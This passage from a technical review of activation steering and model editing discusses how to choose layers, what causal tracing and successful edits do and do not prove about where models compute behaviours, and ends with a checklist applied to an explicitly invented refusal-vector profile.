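
On Qwen-7B, no method gained even one percentage point over the unsteered model, and the methods differed by at most 0.3 points. That difference is too small to rank them with only 600 questions in total. A random middle layer also came within about 3.5 points of the best method on every model except Qwen-3B.

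Layers differ more on individual tasks than in averages over tasks. On the conscientiousness task, steering Llama-8B at early layers left the result near the baseline, steering at layer 15 improved it, and steering at some other layers lowered it below the baseline. On the same task in Qwen-3B, steering at layer 21, which LayerNavigator selected, lowered the result from 69.4% to 61.3%, while steering at layer 35 raised it to 77.9%.

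In 15 comparisons that allowed steering at one, two or three layers, the length-1 version beat LayerNavigator in 10, tied in one and lost in four. The original version won seven, tied in one and lost seven. The length-1 version's better record fits poorly with the theory, because Nguyen and colleagues argue that other scores leave out how far the differences extend, and scaling every difference to length 1 discards most of that information.

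The gain on Qwen-3B may also have a simpler cause. The length-1 version ranked layer 35, the last layer, first on all six tasks. If the vector is added after that layer, no later layer processes it, so it changes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits by the same amount on every question, apart from the effect of the final normalization. This shift can correct a general preference for one answer without helping the model tell which answer fits the persona.

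Suppose the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" is 4 on questions where "Yes" fits and 1 on questions where "No" fits. The model then gives the fitting answer a probability of 98% on the first kind and 27% on the second, an average of 63%. Subtracting 2.5 from every logit difference gives 82% on both kinds. The average rises by 19 points, even though the model distinguishes the questions no better than before. Balancing the answers when building the vector should reduce this effect, but Tan and colleagues found answer biases even in vectors built from balanced data. Reporting the two kinds of question separately would show whether a higher average came from a shift toward one answer.

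Nguyen and colleagues also compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, which steers the model before choosing layers. W2S-Multi measures the effect of each layer on 200 labelled questions per task, then trains a small network to pick layers for each new question. Averaged over budgets of one to three layers, W2S-Multi scored 81.3% and the original TopoSteer 78.9%. The whole evaluation took 15.9 minutes per model with W2S-Multi and 8.4 with TopoSteer, so avoiding the layer sweep saved only a few minutes on these tasks. The length-1 version of TopoSteer averages slightly higher than W2S-Multi, at about 81.5%, but only because of Qwen-3B. On the other four models, W2S-Multi leads by 84.4% to 82.8%. It also reached 89.0% on Qwen-7B, so layer choice can matter for that model if each question gets its own layers.

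### The best layer depends on the concept

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied steering with a single vector, using another language model to judge the responses. The best layers and strengths differed from concept to concept, so testing every concept at one fixed layer can make a steerable concept look unsteerable. The range of layers and strengths that worked was wide for some concepts and narrow for others.

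To find promising layers, Robertson and colleagues collected 500 differences per layer at the last token of the prompt and computed their average agreement:

$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\delta_i,\delta_j)$$

Layers with high agreement were more likely to steer well at a suitable strength. The researchers then used an automatic search that chose each new combination of layer and strength based on earlier results. When restricted to the 15 layers with the highest agreement, the search needed 39.8% fewer trials on average to reach 95% of its best result. They report that the restriction mostly kept the quality of the final result, which matters because a search with a lower peak could reach 95% of that peak more quickly.

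In the small example, this agreement is 0.91 for layer A and 0.58 for layer B, the opposite of TopoSteer's ranking. Differences in method could explain the conflict. Robertson and colleagues judged free text, tried several strengths and recorded the differences before the model had answered, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured "Yes" and "No" at one strength and recorded the differences after adding the answer. Neither score is reliable enough to choose a layer without testing it.

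*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) gives an example of a concept that is best steered in fairly late layers. Shou and Guan steered eight models' ratings of jealousy in short stories, using one vector for whether the other person did better and another for whether the subject mattered to the protagonist. A vector for the day of the week served as a control. Steering was erratic in early layers and strongest in middle-to-late ones (from layer 23 onwards in Gemma-3-12B). The control vector had little effect in those later layers.

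Probes had also performed well at some early layers. Vectors from those layers worked poorly as probes in later layers, which suggests that the vectors had picked up wording or sentence length. However, Shou and Guan apparently chose the best layer using the same stories as in their final test, which tends to exaggerate the effect at that layer.

Venkatesh's *Negative Before Positive* seems to show an even larger difference between concepts, with the effect of patching peaking past the middle of the network for good news and near the start for bad news. But the bad-news result may come from how the peak is defined. Patching in a bad-news state should lower the score for positive words, and Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the "maximum" change in that score. If patching changed the score by −0.2 at layer 2 and by −3 at layer 15, layer 2 would count as the peak because −0.2 is the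 larger number, even though patching there did almost nothing.

The paper doesn't mention taking absolute values. The steering results also suggest that the early layers were a poor choice. In Llama-3.2-1B the bad-news vector moved the score strongly in the wrong direction, and in the two Qwen models its effect was weak. Selecting a layer by its largest effect requires specifying the intended sign first.

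### Steering several layers at once

Adding vectors at more layers can strengthen an effect or reverse it. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama-3B towards self-improvement at the layers LayerNavigator chose, the result rose from 71.0% without steering to 76.0% with one layer and 82.0% with two, but fell to 64.2% with three. Perplexity barely changed, so measuring fluency alone would not have revealed the drop.

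One likely reason is that the total change gets too large. A vector of average differences at layer 20 already includes what earlier layers contributed to the difference. If the researcher adds the full difference at layer 10 and most of it remains at layer 20, adding the full difference again there moves the state almost twice as far as intended. Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding layers one at a time, recomputing the vectors and scores after each step. This sometimes changed which method performed best but didn't consistently improve the results.

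In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) compared steering one layer with steering all layers. They trained small sets of extra weights to make models use archaic language, bullet points or many analogies. They measured how the state at each layer changes as those weights are gradually switched on, and used the average change as the steering vector. For the single-layer test, they chose the layer with the greatest separation between the two classes. The table shows how often a classifier found the intended style, averaged over the three styles and their combinations.

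| Model | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% |

In Mistral, analogies fell from 16.6% to 0.3% with all-layer steering, while bullet points stayed about as common. All-layer steering was also spread differently across the layers of each model. From the vectors' squared lengths, Kunda and colleagues calculated that it was as concentrated as steering spread equally over about 7 layers in Qwen, 11 in Mistral and 20 in Gemma. Qwen gained most from steering concentrated in a few layers, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

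### A procedure for choosing

1. Divide the prompts into three sets: one for building the vectors, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the final test.
2. Decide which outcome to measure, which direction counts as success, and how much damage to fluency and other tasks is acceptable.
3. If the outcome is the probability of a token, sweep every layer at several strengths, scaled to the norm of the states.
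4. If someone has to judge written text, start with every fourth or fifth layer at about three strengths. Add the layers that a score ranks highest, then search more finely around the best results.
5. If several settings perform about equally well, choose one whose neighbouring layers and strengths also work.
6. Run the final test once. Include the unsteered model, a random vector of the same length and a randomly chosen middle layer.
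7. Add a second layer only if one isn't enough. Divide the original strength between the two layers first.
8. Repeat the search for each new concept and model.

The following signs suggest that a choice has failed.

| Sign | Possible cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The result is below the unsteered baseline | The vector is too strong or works in reverse at this layer | Lower the strength, then try subtracting the vector |
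| Balanced yes-or-no questions average about 50% | The model gives the same answer to every question | Report questions where "Yes" fits and where "No" fits separately |
| Adding and subtracting the vector have the same effect | The vector disturbs the model in general | Compare it with random vectors |
| One layer works but its neighbours don't | The result is noise, or the effective range is narrow | Test all three layers on more prompts |
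| Only the last layer works | The vector directly promotes certain tokens | Change the answer format or measure longer responses |
| The behaviour improves but perplexity rises sharply | The total push is too large | Use a lower strength or fewer layers |

On Qwen-3B's conscientiousness task, steering at the three layers selected by LayerNavigator gave 51.6%, which shows both of the first two signs. If steering fails at every layer and every reasonable strength, the problem is more likely the vector than the layer, and the researcher should try building the vector from different prompts.

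## What a peak in the profile proves and does not prove

A layer can be a good place to steer a behaviour without being where the model normally produces it. But researchers often take a peak in a layer profile as evidence that "behaviour X happens at layer N". They may then infer that this is the layer whose weights they should edit, that a vector that works there is part of the model's own computation, or that other interventions will also work best there. Experiments have shown that each of these inferences can be wrong.

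### From a traced layer to the layer to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer for their editing method, ROME. Causal tracing hides the subject with noise and then restores clean states. ROME changes the output matrix of one MLP block. The block then adds a new vector to its output, mainly when it processes the chosen subject, so that the model gives a new answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the trace of a fact predicts where editing that fact works. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, and edited each one separately at nine layers. One edit made the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. Where $p$ is the probability of the new answer, they scored each edit as

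$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, an edit that raises the new answer's probability from 2% to 51% scores 0.5. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

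These figures partly reflect a ceiling, because ROME averaged over 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the trace to predict. The 94.7% probably comes mostly from the last layer, where a change at the subject can no longer affect the prediction. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the trace added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noised subject, which closely resembles tracing. Even for that goal, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the trace.

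Causal tracing correctly suggested editing at the subject's last token, but it did not predict the best layer for editing an individual fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose an MLP block's internal state has two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts, but nothing later uses it. The second can change the output, but it is 0 for both prompts. The donor's state is (1, 0) and the recipient's is (−1, 0). Patching only along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ gives

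$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt 2} = (0, 1)$$

The patch sets the second coordinate to 1, a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. Patching the whole state would not have changed the output. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME-style weight edit can have about the same effect as such a patch. They think this illusion is less likely in the residual stream than inside MLP blocks.

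A successful edit is weak evidence about where a model normally produces a behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With ordinary steering vectors, heads chosen for high probe accuracy worked much better than random ones. When Wang and Veitch optimized the change for each set of heads, random sets often worked just as well. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these each matched fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. An optimized change may create a new route to the behaviour, so these results don't show that all the heads normally affect truthfulness.

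Location may matter more for how long an edit lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) changed which sport models associated with certain athletes. They compared editing components chosen by causal tracing with editing the MLP blocks that look up the sport, which they located by finding where a probe's accuracy rose fastest. They then retrained the edited models on the true answers for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks. Relearning could distinguish the methods only in this task, because it was too easy or too hard in the paper's other editing tasks.

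In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which the right location is known. They trained the models on invented people's personal details, and each group of people's details could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tested three methods for removing the details, scoring how well each method's changes distinguished the right weights from the rest, where chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, none of the three scored above 0.515, although one suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the right weights. The method given the right weights scored 0.915, and its model leaked the fewest addresses after further training. For phone and licence numbers, these two methods were equally resistant to leaks. The assigned weights were scattered across most layers, so the study tests the precision of weight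 edits, not the choice of layer.

Later work on choosing a layer mostly supports measuring edit success directly. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of three models. Using one fixed layer for each model and dataset usually worked almost as well as using the best layer for each fact. On biographies in Gemma3-12B, where the gap was large, accuracy on the edited facts was 93% with the best layer for each fact, 85% with the fixed layer and 68% with the layer chosen by causal tracing. They also propose scoring each layer by multiplying its gradients for the old and new answers. A gradient describes how changing the weights would affect an answer's probability. This score usually found better layers than tracing did, and in GPT-2 XL it was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

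Park and Jo also chose layers by direct measurement, because the best range overlapped with the one found by causal tracing but did not match it. *Moir* (2026) still follows the older practice of using causal tracing to choose a block of layers for each model.

### From successful steering to the model's own computation

Adding a vector can change the answer by changing a value that the model computes with, or by pushing the model towards the new answer in some other way. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) distinguished these cases using a task with known rules. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred, while the rest is a hidden bit that also depends on their order.

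The researchers changed the residual stream at layer 12, at the token where the hidden bit appears, while the written token stayed the same. To make the residual stream represent the opposite bit, they added the difference between the average states for the two bit values, projected onto 16 directions.

Suppose the written bit is 1 and the edit changes the model's internal value for it to 0. In a simplified version of the task, one move keeps the bit and another flips it. If the model computes with the edited value, it should write 0 after the move that keeps the bit and 1 after the move that flips it. A vector that only promotes the output "0" would produce 0 in both cases.

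The model computed with the edited value. When the edited and original values led to different results, its next bit followed the edited value 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another. Equally complex edits in random directions had this effect about 2% of the time. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's answer tended to change accordingly. They also copied in a state from another run, where the next bit had been the opposite of what the current move required. The model still followed the current move 80% and 90% of the time under the two sets of rules, so it was not just copying the next answer from the other run.

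The edit also affected later steps. When the model wrote its own list of states, its final answer followed the edited value 72% and 85% of the time, counting only runs that were correct up to the edit. Mistral-7B gave similar results for the next step. Models that had not learned to write intermediate states stayed near chance, although a probe could read the bit perfectly at the edited token.

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, which are built by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. The task was changing verbs from present to past tense for Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish for Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten examples. Correct prompts paired each input with its right output, while shuffled prompts paired inputs with the wrong outputs.

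The researchers gave each model a shuffled prompt and tried to restore the right answer by changing only the last token's state. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative. As a reference, they copied in the correct prompt's state at the chosen layer and every later one. The table shows each effect as a percentage of that reference, averaged over 64 prompts per model.

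| Change to the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's state at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Natural difference, as long as the full vector | 61% | −10% |
| Vector for another task, same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same length | 18% | −32% |

The natural size is the distance between the states for the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. The full vectors were 77 times that long in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, so they didn't work by recreating the state the model normally reaches there. Only the intended vector had a clear positive effect in Llama, but in Qwen a vector for another task worked at least as well, so the direction wasn't specific to the task in that model.

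The state-tracking experiment shows that the edit changed a value the model computes with, because the same edit had different, predictable effects after different moves. The tense and translation experiments show only that the answer changed, because they include no later operation that could reveal whether the model treats the vector as "translate into Spanish".

The natural state may have a small effect because the model has not yet brought the task information to the last token at the layers where the state was patched. The researchers added the vectors after blocks 7 and 8, about a quarter of the way through the models, but the heads used to build the vectors appear to be in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. Patching the natural state after those heads would be a fairer test of whether the vector resembles a state that the model uses at any depth. The reference doesn't test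 this either, because it also replaces the state after the last layer, and that replacement alone gives the correct prompt's next-token prediction.

Shih and colleagues also chose the tasks, layers and strengths because steering worked well there, so the experiment can't show how often steering works in this way. The choice may also have favoured large vectors. They multiplied the vectors by 15 and 10. The reported lengths appear to include this scaling, in which case the original vectors were only about 5 and 2.6 times the natural size. The two models also differed in task, layer and strength, so the contrast may not be due to the models themselves.

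In another test on four tasks, the researchers added a vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until blocks 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama to subtract it. This suggests that the models don't quickly convert the vector into a separate, lasting representation of the task. However, if later layers have already cancelled half of the vector, subtracting all of it leaves a vector half the original size in the opposite direction. Measuring how much of the vector remains before subtracting it would show whether this happened.

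### From one measure of importance to another

Different measures can also pick out different layers as responsible for the same failure. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studied how typos, scanning errors and similar changes make models fail at maths problems. They measured three things at each layer:

- **Sensitivity:** how much the error changes the direction of the average state, calculated as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted versions.
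- **Benefit of restoration:** the share of failures that patching in the clean state corrects.
- **Capacity for repair:** the change in accuracy on corrupted text after training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in a few neighbouring layers.

The patching analysis focuses on Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the two models in the main comparison where patching every layer corrected at least 80% of failures. In these models, sensitivity correlated negatively with the benefit of restoring the clean state (−0.72 to −0.88). Restoration helped most in early layers, roughly 1 to 8. In Llama, the disturbance grew with depth.

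As with Billa's correlations, trends with depth could account for much of this. Neighbouring layers are so similar that Labiosa and colleagues estimate an effective sample of only three to five layers. Because the benefit of restoration varies with depth, the patches can't have replaced the state at every position. Typos often change the number of tokens, which may have made matching positions impossible.

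The adapter results are easier to interpret. The table shows the change in accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points, for the three models with usable results.

| Model | First layers | Worst group of layers | Last layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −7.8 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

A patch supplies the exact clean state for one problem, while an adapter applies a learned correction to every input, including clean text. Labiosa and colleagues propose that early adapters do harm by disturbing all the layers after them, and they found that early adapters did change later states more on clean text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because adapters in the first layers did less harm than those somewhat deeper. In Phi-3.5, the worst adapters were also beyond the layers where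 restoring the clean state helped most, so the paper's claim that its diagnostics identify the worst layers for adapters is too strong. Its results do show that a layer where patching works is not necessarily a good place to train an adapter.

### A checklist applied to an invented profile

These questions help to judge a claim about a layer:

1. Which values does the architecture determine?
2. Is the peak clear on new prompts, compared with other layers and random vectors?
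3. How much of the effect is direct?
4. Does the vector still work at its natural size, and does removing it matter?
5. Does a later operation use the changed value as the claim predicts?
6. Has anyone tested the intervention that the claim recommends?

**The numbers in this example are invented.** A model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Researchers build a refusal vector at each of five layers and add it at the last prompt token, scaled to 20% of the state's norm. They measure the logit of "Sorry" minus that of "Sure" on 200 new prompts. Each steering effect has a 95% uncertainty of ±0.3. For the patches, they copy the last token's state from a refused request into a similar harmless request that ends in the same token.

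| Invented measurement | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 91% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Effect of the refusal vector | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Effect of a random vector | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Effect with later layers frozen | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Share of the donor's output restored by a patch | 2% | 15% | 55% | 90% | 100% |

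At layer 18, the natural difference between refused and answered prompts is only 2% of the state's norm. A vector of that size has an effect of 0.2 ± 0.3, and removing its direction from refused prompts changes the logit difference by −0.2 ± 0.3.

| Claim | Supported? | Reason or next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 is the best of the five layers for steering at this strength | Yes | Its effect is more than twice the next largest. Layers 13 to 23 still need a finer search |
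| Later layers produce most of the effect at layer 18 | Yes | They account for 2.1 of the 2.4 |
| The last token's state gradually comes to determine the refusal | Yes | Patches restore 15% at layer 12 and 90% at layer 24. The architecture guarantees the 100% at layer 31 |
| The model decides to refuse at layer 18 | No | The patches show a gradual change. Patch the separate contributions of layers 12 to 24 to find which ones cause it |
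| The model normally relies on this direction | Not yet | The vector is ten times its natural size, and the removal result is unclear. Use more prompts, remove the direction at several layers, and check for self-repair |
| The vector makes the model represent "I should refuse" | Not yet | Ask for "A" to refuse and "B" to comply, then swap the letters. The effect should switch with them |
| Layer 6 has no information about refusal | No | The probe is 91% accurate, though it may be reading related wording. Patch the request's own tokens, since the information may not have reached the last token |
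| Fine-tuning layer 18 is the best way to reduce refusals | Not yet | Fine-tune several layers separately, then compare refusals, performance on other tasks, and how easily the old behaviour returns |
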